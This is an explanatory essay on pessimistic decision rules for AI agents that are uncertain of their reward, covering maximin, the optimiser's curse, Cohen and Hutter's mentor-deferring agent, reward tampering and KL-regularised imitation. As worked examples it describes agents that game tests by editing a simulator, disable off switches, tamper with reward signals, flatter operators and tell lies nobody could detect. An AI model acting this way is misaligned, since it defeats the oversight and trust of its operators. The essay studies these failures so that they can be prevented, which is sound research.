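| Policy | Candidate 1 (0.6) | Candidate 2 (0.4) | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
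| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| Act, but let people stop it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Disable the switch, study people, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Uncertainty makes the agent prefer deferring to acting at once, but averaging and maximin both favour the last policy. People do well out of this if one of the two candidate rewards is true, but if neither is, the agent may do something terrible and nobody can stop it. Pessimism would not help anyone in the 2022 essay's example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

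Designers could add "a reward that isn't on the list" to the set, and specify that disabling the switch is a disaster under that reward. Maximin would then reject the last policy for as long as that candidate remained. Keeping it in the set is difficult because the agent needs a reason to go on doubting conclusions that all its evidence supports, and ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't provide one.

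### Candidates that diverge outside training

In the lava and relocated-coin examples, candidate rewards that agreed in training disagree in a new situation. It is less clear that they disagree badly enough to matter. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests that plausible candidates should overlap a good deal with the true reward, because they are all attempts to extend the same evidence. An option that scores well on most of them would then rarely score terribly on the rest. The discussion below the essay ends in doubt about whether this overlap is large enough to rely on. People checked the candidates against familiar behaviour, and a strong optimiser may find options that are nothing like it.

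How much is lost when candidate rewards diverge also depends on the available compromises. Armstrong explains this with the Pareto boundary, the set of policies where raising one candidate's score means lowering another's. Suppose two candidates give a policy scores of x and y, and the best combinations lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1. An agent that weights the candidates equally picks the policy that scores 0.71 on both. If it mistakenly gives the first candidate a probability of 0.6, it picks a policy that scores 0.83 and 0.55, a modest loss on the second. If the best combinations instead lie on the straight line x + y = 1, the same small error moves the agent to a policy that scores 1 and 0.

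Armstrong expects the bad case more often when one candidate reward penalises what another rewards than when the two only compete for resources. His example of such antagonism is a goal of creating happy lives alongside negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts. So when candidate rewards disagree outside training, pessimism is needed mainly if an averaging agent would not choose the available compromises.

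### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a robot compares three routes, each worth 10 points. Each of its estimates is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low. The robot takes the route with the highest estimate. That estimate is 7 if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, and 13 otherwise, so it averages 12.25. On average, the robot expects 12.25 points and gets 10, although none of its estimates is biased. With ten routes, the average highest estimate rises to 12.99.

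Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It weakens when the options differ more in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed the numbers in one of their simulations but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out.

Using several candidate rewards adds another form of the curse, because an agent that maximises their average puts its effort into the ones that happen to be easy to satisfy. Armstrong thinks putting the candidates on a common scale removes this form of it.

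Bayesian correction can also remove the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend this method, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. The robot should adjust its estimate for each route towards what it knows about routes in general, as in the earlier example, where an agent that expected a noisy reward signal corrected a reading of 10 down to 2. If the adjustment is correct, the highest estimate is no longer too high on average, so there is no bias left for a worst-case rule to correct.

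The best reply is in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which argues that the adjustment works only if the agent's prior is accurate or the agent has learned from experience how far off its estimates tend to be. Experience teaches the agent a lot about the errors in common estimates but little about those in extreme ones, which optimisation favours.

The distribution of the errors also matters. Suppose true values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. An option with an estimate of 10 then has an average true value of 5, because a true value and an error of about 5 each are far more likely than one of about 10 and the other near 0. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* attributes this to the normal distribution's thin tail, where fewer than 1 percent of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Now suppose that one option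 in a thousand has an error of 10. An option with an estimate of 10 is almost certainly one of these, so its average true value is about 0. An agent that wrongly assumed normal errors would still expect 5. Lowering the estimates of unfamiliar options guards against this mistake even if the agent doesn't know how common large errors are.

### A theorem about capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* takes the premise about strong optimisers further. Its agent knows the environment and brings about whatever outcome a fixed proxy ranks highest. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them.

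The paper calls the result catastrophic when the average true reward falls below a threshold s, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the true reward obtained when a capable agent optimises an arbitrary reward, which could rearrange the world beyond recognition.

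The main theorem says how much a proxy must convey about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

Information is measured in bits, and u is a number slightly above the lower baseline. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that an informed agent could bring it about. The largest of these probabilities is p.

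The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. In effect, the agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can achieve. If each outcome is attainable one time in a thousand, the agent will typically pass about a thousand entries, so roughly the first thousand all need to be safe. With s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

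The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list. An outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives.

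These figures depend on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout is bad in one course of events gives no information about a blackout in another. Human preferences are not independent in this way. An extension of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups that share a reward, but it still treats the groups as independent of each other, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. If "the lights stay on and nobody tampers with the tests" counted as one group that was nearly always attainable, the bound in the example would fall to a few bits. The paper argues that a group may be no more attainable than its members if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together. That may hold for small groups of nearly identical records, but it seems doubtful for broad ones. The theorem identifies a way for competence to become dangerous,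 but it doesn't establish how closely real preferences meet its conditions.

The theorem doesn't single out pessimism as the remedy either. An agent that scores each outcome by its lowest reward in a candidate set fixed in advance is still maximising one fixed function of outcomes, so the theorem applies to it too. Unless the set contains enough information about the true reward, this agent ends in catastrophe.

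Restraint does help in the model. The paper also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalised for moving away from the harmless, uninformed policies. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then no matter how few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than those policies. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but gives no method for finding it. The theorems also don't cover an agent that keeps learning about the designer's wishes while it works, which the paper proposes as a way to reduce risk without giving up capability.

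### The pot of gold

Even if the agent overestimates its options, caution is worthwhile only if it prevents losses larger than the gains it gives up. It doesn't in the pot-of-gold case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Suppose an unfamiliar glowing cell has a 0.9 probability of being gold, which earns 100 points, and a 0.1 probability of being lava, which loses 10. Stepping on it earns 90 − 1 = 89 points on average, but a maximin robot still walks round it.

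The defence of the premise is that, in practice, causing a disaster is much worse than failing to help. A household robot that fails to tidy a room loses only a little time, whereas one that burns the house down can't undo the damage. This is persuasive when things are already tolerable and the agent could ruin them. It is less persuasive for an agent that searches for medical treatments, because too much caution could mean missing a treatment that would save someone's life.

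Armstrong turns his reasons for fearing an averaging robot into conditions under which people should not unduly fear it. The prior has to include the true reward without penalising it, the candidates have to be on a common scale, and the learning process has to allow for any diminishing returns. The agent also has to average over its candidates rather than just follow the most probable one. If one candidate has a probability of 0.4 and two others, each with 0.3, agree, an agent that follows the most probable one ignores the shared view of the other two, which has a combined probability of 0.6.

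He thinks the condition on the prior is the hardest to ensure. When some of the conditions fail, good compromises between the candidates still reduce the damage. If he is right, the need for pessimism depends largely on whether designers can meet these conditions, so someone who doubts that they can has a reason for caution even if they don't dislike risk for its own sake.

### Expected utility and ambiguity aversion

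The most general objection to pessimism comes from expected utility theory, according to which the best option is the one with the highest average value. Alice's robot assigned a probability of 0.3 to a 10-point lava penalty, so crossing a lava cell to save 4 points is worth 4 − 3 = 1 point on average. This average already includes the possible loss, so a planner that adds a further penalty for it counts the loss twice.

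The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection in 1975 to the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin to choose principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, someone must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a far better one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires her to stay in New York, however small the risk.

One answer is that probabilities are the wrong tool when the danger responds to the agent's choice. A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes an opponent who buries landmines along a vehicle's possible routes. If there are two roads and one mine, a driver who considers both roads equally dangerous may as well always take the left one. An opponent who can predict this will put the mine there. Planning for the worst placement leads the driver to choose at random, which limits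 the risk of hitting the mine to one half. No opponent puts lava in the robot's path, but an optimiser that searches for the highest estimated reward tends to find the places where the estimate is wrong, which can have much the same effect.

Another answer is to question the figure of 0.3. People often prefer a known risk to one of unknown size, which is called ambiguity aversion. For example, if one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, since red and black would both have to be less than 50 percent likely.

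Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this attitude a formal basis in 1989. They relaxed one of the standard axioms of rational choice and showed that a person who satisfies the resulting axioms acts as if she calculated an option's average value under each of a set of probability distributions and judged the option by the lowest average.

In the lava example, the robot might consider any probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.6 reasonable. The average value of crossing then ranges from 3 to −2, so the robot goes round. If evidence narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest average would be 1 and the robot would cross. Under the same rule, Harsanyi's job-seeker can fly if she considers only tiny probabilities of a crash reasonable. Maximin over the candidates corresponds to a range from 0 to 1, which evidence can narrow only by eliminating a candidate.

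A defender of expected utility can answer that uncertainty about a probability can be averaged over like any other uncertainty. If the robot treats every figure between 0.1 and 0.6 as equally likely, the average is 0.35, and crossing has an expected value of half a point. This reasoning is sound if the robot's weighting of those figures can be trusted. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* accepts that maximising the average is best if the true reward is drawn from the agent's distribution, but considers that assumption unrealistic because the world is far more complicated than any distribution an agent can work with.

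The essay adds that an agent maximising average value may ignore the true reward even when it has substantial weight. Suppose the true reward has a probability of 0.4, the other candidates agree with each other, and all values lie between 0 and 1. An option worth 1 under the others and 0 under the true reward averages 0.6, so the agent prefers it to a compromise worth 0.55 under every candidate. The true reward is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its weight is above one half. A reply in the comments is that this assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the candidates include steep losses when something essential disappears, an averaging agent will be less likely to sacrifice it.

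Ambiguity aversion seems a better foundation for pessimism than maximin. It supports caution about lava, where the robot's probability came from its prior and was never tested in training, and ordinary averaging for grass, where there is evidence. But the theory doesn't specify how wide the range of probabilities should be, so designers have to choose it.

### Paralysis, the negated reward and the emergency

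Every version of maximin assumes that some policy is good enough under all the candidate rewards. The clearest counterexample is a set that contains both a reward and its negation, like the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because no policy's lowest value can then be above zero. If an agent could cure a disease for 100 points or tidy a shelf for 1, the lowest values of these options would be −100 and −1, so it would prefer to tidy the shelf. It would prefer achieving nothing to either option, because that scores 0 under both rewards.

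Defenders of pessimism can reply that an idle agent fails harmlessly. In the grid example from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a coding agent that does nothing leaves the utility company with the grid its staff already ran. This is a good reply as long as the staff are still there and the situation is stable.

In an emergency, doing nothing is the harmful choice. Suppose a building catches fire, and a security robot that has never seen a fire controls a locked exit. One candidate reward function gives −100 points if people are trapped, while another covers only security and gives −5 for opening the door.

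| Policy | Candidate 1: safety of people | Candidate 2: security only | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 |

On these figures, a maximin robot opens the door. But its designers may have set the reward for doing nothing to 0 under every candidate, so that the robot does nothing when it is unsure. Opening the door then scores 100 under one candidate and −5 under the other, so the robot leaves it locked. The zero point was chosen for safety in ordinary situations, but here it causes the disaster. A robot using minimax regret opens the door on either scale, because its largest regret is 5 if it opens the door and 100 if it does nothing.

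Choosing a different rule can't solve the problem in every case. If a third candidate gave −100 for opening the door, because dangerous material might escape, both policies would have a lowest value of −100 on the original scale. Maximin would then rank them equally, even if that candidate were extremely improbable.

### Pruning, selective pessimism and questions

Designers can reduce paralysis by removing candidate rewards that nobody could plausibly have meant. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the proxy counts pieces of metal and the true reward counts nails. The proxy also fits a mirror-image candidate, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. A factory that makes 100 pieces, 20 of them nails, scores 20 under the first candidate and 180 under the second. The average is 100, the same as the proxy's score, so an agent that found both candidates equally likely would keep maximising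 the number of pieces. The essay argues that rewards like the mirror image make no sense as something people want. Removing the mirror image lowers the factory's average score to 20, the number of nails it made.

Removing a negated reward works in the same way, but the agent can't do it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward and its negation are about equally simple, so someone has to supply an assumption about people. Pruning by probability alone also risks discarding the only candidate that penalises lava.

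Designers can also limit pessimism to selected questions. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per dirt cell and either 1 or 4 points per grass cell, with equal probability. It doesn't know whether it would lose 0 or 10 points per lava cell. It can take a lawn route with two cells of dirt and one of grass, a lava route with two of dirt and one of lava, or a detour with five of dirt. Under full maximin, these routes score −6, −12 and −5, so the robot takes the detour. If it assumes the worst only about lava and averages over grass, the scores are −4.5, −12 and −5, so it crosses the lawn. It still avoids lava, and on average it loses half a point less than on the detour. However, the designers have to know which questions matter, and the robot takes no special precaution against a danger they leave out.

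An agent that is unsure of the reward can ask the designer instead of avoiding the risk, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key to dealing with wrongly specified rewards. Strict maximin, though, can discourage an agent from asking. Suppose a question about the glowing cell takes 1 point off the robot's score and always gets the right answer. If the robot asks, it ends up with 99 points if the cell is gold and −1 if it is lava. Walking past without asking is worth 0 in both cases, so a maximin robot walks past. An averaging robot prefers asking to walking past, since asking is worth 89.1 − 0.1 = 89 points on average, but stepping straight onto the cell is also worth 89, so it is indifferent between those two. A minimax-regret robot asks, because the largest regret from asking is 1, compared with 10 for stepping onto the cell and 100 for walking past.

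Asking questions also takes time, which a robot in a burning building may not have, and the person who answers has to understand what the agent has found. A mentor who can take over whenever the agent hesitates would supply an acceptable policy when the agent has none of its own.

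## An agent that plans for the worst model and defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with deference to a mentor, who may be a human operator or a program that people already trust. They prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that it will probably never cause certain kinds of event for the first time, including disasters that nobody thought to describe to it. The agent would need far more computing power than any machine has, so the proofs show what pessimism could achieve in principle.

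### World-models as candidates

The agent's candidates are world-models. A world-model takes the history so far and the agent's next action, and gives a probability for each observation and reward that could follow. It therefore combines a candidate reward with an account of how the environment works. Two world-models might differ only in the reward, such as the reward for crossing lava, or only in how the environment works, such as whether a push would break a vase. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale the discounted totals so that values do too.

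In a complex environment, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, and what was safe yesterday may not be safe today. Repeating only actions that the mentor has already taken in the same state is a simpler way to be cautious, and it can work on a small grid, but it isn't enough here. Cohen and Hutter therefore let predictions depend on the whole history. They assume that the agent's list of world-models, which may be infinite, includes the true one, whose probabilities match the observations and rewards that the agent actually receives.

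The agent updates the probabilities of its world-models by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, just enough for their combined posterior probability to exceed β, and follows the maximin policy, the one with the highest worst-case value across those models. If one model has a posterior of 0.90, an agent with β = 0.85 considers only that model and plans as if it were certain. Raising β adds less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which planning for the worst conceivable outcome did more harm than good. This is a reason to leave out the least probable models.

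### When the agent asks

A pessimist that fears a corridor never enters it, and so never finds out whether the fear was justified. The mentor solves this problem by sometimes walking down the corridor while the agent watches. At every step, the agent decides as follows whether to ask:

1. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
2. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, and one model of the mentor from a separate posterior based on the mentor's past choices. X is the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
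3. It draws a random positive number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
4. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks the mentor when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time. If the gap between X and Y shrinks to 0.02, it asks 1 percent of the time. Because the agent draws the models at random, it occasionally asks because of an improbable model in which the mentor does very well.

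When Y = 0, every available policy is as bad as possible under some model in the set, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them and defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only a finite number of times, assuming that the rewards actually received never fall below some small positive number.

### Matching the mentor and the coin-flip example

The performance results hold with probability 1. Any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero over time, as does the probability that the agent asks the mentor.

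A world-model that keeps making wrong predictions loses posterior probability, so the models in the agent's set come to agree with the true one about the consequences of the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the mentor could still do much better. The agent would then keep asking with at least some fixed probability, and would see enough of the mentor's actions for the models to agree about their consequences too. The worst-case value of the mentor's policy would approach its true value. Since the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it would be doing about as well as the mentor or better, which contradicts the supposition. Once the mentor has no such advantage, the agent has little reason to ask.

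The results give no estimate of how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody can bound an agent's total regret in general environments, because such environments can contain inescapable traps. The guarantee also compares the two policies starting from the agent's current situation. For example, a delivery robot that has driven into a ditch is compared with a mentor who takes over in the ditch.

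The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose the only actions are heads and tails, heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point, and the mentor flips a fair coin. The mentor's policy is worth 0.75. An agent that alternated between the two actions would have the same long-run average, but its discounted value just before each tails would be lower (0.74 if γ is 0.9). The performance guarantee rules out this recurring shortfall. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent must choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. An observer recording the actions would eventually be 99 percent certain that they did not come from a fair coin. Raising β therefore doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor, so the agent's safety can't come from resembling the mentor.

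For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit a pattern that is 99 percent likely to be real, and they think people very often overlook such patterns.

### The precedent theorem

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened in the agent's history, which includes the steps that the mentor chose. It applies to any event that a program can recognise from the history and the next action within set limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one that causes such an event for the first time. Suppose the event is that an action cuts off a town's power. The proof goes as follows:

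1. Take the true world-model and make a copy that gives the same predictions until a blackout happens. After that, the copy predicts a reward of 0 for ever.
2. The copy needs only a little extra code, to check for a blackout and then switch off the reward. It is therefore also on the agent's list. Its prior probability is c_E × w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior of the true model and c_E is a fraction that depends on the event.
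3. Until a blackout happens, the true model and the copy fit the evidence equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factors, so the copy's posterior stays at c_E times the true model's, however much data the agent collects.
4. The models outside the agent's set hold less than 1 − β of the posterior between them. If the copy holds more than that, it must be in the set.
5. With the copy in the set, any action that causes a blackout has a worst-case value of 0. The agent takes some other action with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

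Misleading observations could still push the true model's posterior so low that the copy drops out of the set. This is unlikely. The probability that the true model ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1 percent, and the same rule holds for other fractions. The result is

P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Suppose w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the true model's posterior stays above 0.001, so the copy's posterior stays above about 10⁻⁹. A 99 percent guarantee therefore requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁹, which makes β about 0.999999999. At β = 0.95, the right-hand side of the formula is about −524,000, so there is no guarantee.

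Even these figures are optimistic. If the prior halves with every extra bit of code, c_E = 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to an event that takes 20 bits to specify, less than three characters of text. An event that took 1,000 bits would require 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁰⁴. Cohen and Hutter note that designers can raise w(μ) by letting the mentor act first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. But raising w(μ) from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the permitted 1 − β only nine times larger, and harmless experience does not change c_E.

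But one value of β protects against many events at once. The protection fails only if the true model's posterior falls too far, so the same 99 percent probability covers every event with a c_E of at least 2⁻²⁰. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same probability, the agent gains nothing from using such an event as a step towards something else, so it has no reason to bring one about indirectly.

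### Precedents, mentors and missing models

The theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. The agent is as unlikely to cure a disease before the mentor has done so as it is to cause a blackout before the mentor has. Description length is also a poor guide to danger. A world-model in which all reward ends when someone boards a ferry on a Tuesday is absurd, but it may take fewer bits to describe than one in which a blackout ends all reward. If it does, a β high enough to guard against blackouts will also keep the agent off the ferry on Tuesdays. A single Tuesday crossing by the mentor, followed by an ordinary reward, eliminates that model.

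Protection against harmful events fails in the same way. A positive reward after one blackout refutes the copy that predicted zero reward for ever, and the agent may then cause further blackouts if they increase its reward. The theorem still offers some protection, because "a blackout that lasts more than an hour" and "a hundredth blackout" are also events and have their own copies. The agent is therefore unlikely to go beyond the precedent in any way that has a short enough description, but within that limit it can repeat any harm in its history.

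This makes the mentor's mistakes more serious. The theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does, and the agent is certain to ask when every action looks disastrous under some model. Those may also be the situations where a person is most likely to err. Still, Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor only to avoid causing a catastrophe, which is easier than watching the agent and recognising danger in time to stop it, as some other schemes require. A mentor might not realise that a long series of trades will crash a market, but is unlikely to make that series of trades by chance.

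The proofs also assume that the true world-model is on the list. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every model that a computer could run, but no real agent can work with such a list. A shorter list may omit the true model, and then the performance results no longer follow. The argument about copies depends less on this assumption. Any model on the list can have a copy that gives no reward after a blackout, and the copy fits the evidence as well as the original does until a blackout happens. The agent therefore avoids causing one as long as some model, even a slightly wrong one, keeps enough posterior probability for its copy to stay in the set. The proof that this will happen does require the true model to be on the list. The copies resemble the crude candidate that penalises unfamiliar colours in this respect.

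### Tampering with the reward

People usually deliver rewards through a physical process, such as an operator typing a score or a camera measuring a result. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with this process to raise its score. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, studies when tampering would serve an agent's goal.

The problem stems from ambiguous evidence. Suppose an agent receives a high score whenever its operators are satisfied. The reward might measure their satisfaction, or it might simply be the number in the record. Both hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly as long as the record is accurate. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself, and that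 no observation can refute this. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which describes the same work, if the paper's assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for resources such as energy, and win.

Cohen and Hutter explain informally how a pessimistic agent could avoid tampering without determining which of the two hypotheses is correct. Suppose each has probability 0.5, and the agent can work honestly, tamper permanently, or tamper briefly and then continue with whichever policy turned out better.

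| Policy | Reward is the recorded number | Reward is the operators' satisfaction | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tamper permanently | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Tamper briefly, then choose | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

An agent that averages over its hypotheses tests them by tampering with its reward signal. If the tampering works, the agent receives a high number and discards the satisfaction hypothesis, which predicted a low one. The agent is then right about its signal, but it no longer has any reason to care about its operators. A pessimist with both hypotheses in its set works honestly, so it never runs this test and keeps the satisfaction hypothesis.

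The precedent theorem leads to the same result without any hypothesis about satisfaction. If nobody has tampered before, the true world-model has a copy in which tampering ends all reward. The protection again depends on β, and on nobody having tampered with the record and then received a good score. Cohen and Hutter say their account of tampering is informal and that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

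The example also shows that the performance guarantee covers only observed reward, which is a proxy for the reward the designers intended. The "true" world-model in these theorems is the one that correctly predicts the rewards the agent receives, including the high ones it would receive after tampering. Suppose a mentor writes honest reports and earns an average score of 0.6. An agent that earned 0.7 by flattering its operators would satisfy the guarantee, even if its reports were much less useful. Only the precedent theorem protects against this, and it applies only if flattery is new.

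### Training an adversary to imagine the worst

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it evaluates every possible future up to some horizon under every model in the agent's set. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps. If each step allows 4 actions and 10 combinations of observation and reward, there are 40²² futures, or about 10³⁵.

A later version replaces the list of models with two neural networks, one for the agent and one for an adversary, and trains them in a loop:

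1. The agent acts in the real world and records its actions, observations and rewards.
2. The adversary learns a world-model from these records. Its loss, which can include a penalty for complexity, must stay within a set margin of the lowest achievable loss. Within that margin, it tries to give the agent as little reward as possible.
3. The agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, where it can try out actions that nobody has taken in reality.
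4. The agent returns to the real world with its new policy, and the loop starts again.

The margin takes the place of β, and a wider margin makes the agent more pessimistic by letting the adversary choose less plausible models. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen recommends reading about a related method called RAMBO-RL. It learns from a fixed dataset and also trains a policy against a world-model that an adversary adjusts to lower the policy's reward.

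The adversary makes it possible to sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. For truthfulness, the argument has four steps:

1. The designers supply records in which every lie received the lowest possible reward.
2. A world-model in which all lies receive the lowest reward fits these records about as well as the best model does, so it falls within the margin.
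3. Training leads the adversary to this model, or to another that is equally harsh on lies.
4. Lying then has the lowest possible value in the adversary's world, so an agent trained there learns not to lie.

The argument is meant to cover lies that no person could detect. The most probable world-model may well predict punishment only for lies that people notice, but the agent trains in a world-model chosen by the adversary, where it can try an undetectable lie and lose reward for it. Similarly, even if the most probable model predicts punishment only for failed attempts at tampering, the adversary can choose a model that predicts punishment for successful attempts too.

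Step 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the loss counts bits, the margin is 50 bits, and the model in which every lie is punished is 30 bits longer than the best model, so it is allowed. Now suppose that operators believed three lies in the records and rewarded them normally. If that model gives each of these exceptions a probability of one in a thousand, its loss rises by about 10 bits per lie. Its total is then about 60 bits above the best model's, which exceeds the margin, so it is no longer allowed.

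Step 3 depends on imperfect training. Cohen and Hutter's minimum runs over every model in the set, whereas an adversary trained by small adjustments may settle on a model that penalises most lies heavily but a few only lightly. Because the agent is an optimiser, it will tend to find those few. Further rounds of training can close such gaps, but the argument doesn't show that they close all of them. Step 4 has a similar weakness, since a policy that behaves well in the adversary's world might behave differently in the real one if it can tell them apart.

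The safety case also does not show that the agent will say anything useful. On an unfamiliar subject, the records may not stop the adversary from punishing true statements as harshly as lies. The designers can add records of honest answers that earned good rewards, or make the adversary pessimistic only about whether a statement is a lie.

### Eliciting what a model knows

The same approach applies to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a video camera. The system's internal state may encode that a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture of it, while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The designers want to train a reporter, a separate component that reads this internal state and answers whether the diamond is still there.

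The obvious method is to have people label videos and train the reporter to match the labels. If the labels are accurate, they fit both a reporter that translates the information in the system and a reporter that predicts what a person would say after watching the video. The two reporters disagree only about thefts that would fool a person, and the accurately labelled videos include no such thefts.

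For a pessimistic solution, the designers can train many reporters that fit the labels, then raise the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. This works if at least one reporter is a faithful translator, even if nobody knows which. Alternatively, the designers can train a single reporter with a small penalty for answering that the diamond is safe. The labels outweigh the penalty on familiar videos, but where several answers remain plausible, the penalty pushes the reporter towards answering that the diamond is missing.

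This resembles Armstrong's pair of classifiers for lions and huskies, except that it needs no examples of the cases where the reporters disagree. The drawback is that false alarms add up. If 20 reporters each raised one independently on 1 percent of unfamiliar videos, the alarm would go off for 18 percent of them. How to produce a faithful translator is also unsolved. If predicting people's answers is much simpler than translating the system's knowledge, all 20 reporters may predict people's answers and agree that the diamond is safe. Training methods that make such prediction more complex would reduce the number of reporters needed.

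### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models already use a different safeguard. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further on a reward while penalising it for moving too far from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this safeguard weakens as agents become more capable, and that a pessimistic imitator would fix it.

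The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy π and an imitator b, it is

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / b(a)), with the sum running over all actions a

Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it has too little data to rule the action out. An agent that takes the action diverges from the imitator by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The imitator bases its next prediction on what has just happened, so it may now give the same action a probability of 0.99. Repeating the action 50 more times then adds only half a nat in total. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then 7.4 nats, but its divergence from real people is infinite because they would never take the action.

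Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable model of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof uses almost the same device as the precedent theorem. For each model of a person, there is a copy that behaves identently until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest possible reward. Until the event, the copy fits the evidence equally well, so if its program is 20 bits longer, its weight remains at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the copy, and its total divergence from the imitator for the rest of its life is at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Such copies make the pessimist in the precedent theorem avoid unprecedented events, because it takes the minimum over its models, but the imitator takes an average, so they let an agent pursue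 reward after such an event with little divergence.

More data helps very little. It reduces the number of simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

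They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, or word fragments, and earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator. They built the policy so that it could not exceed a fixed KL limit for the whole conversation.

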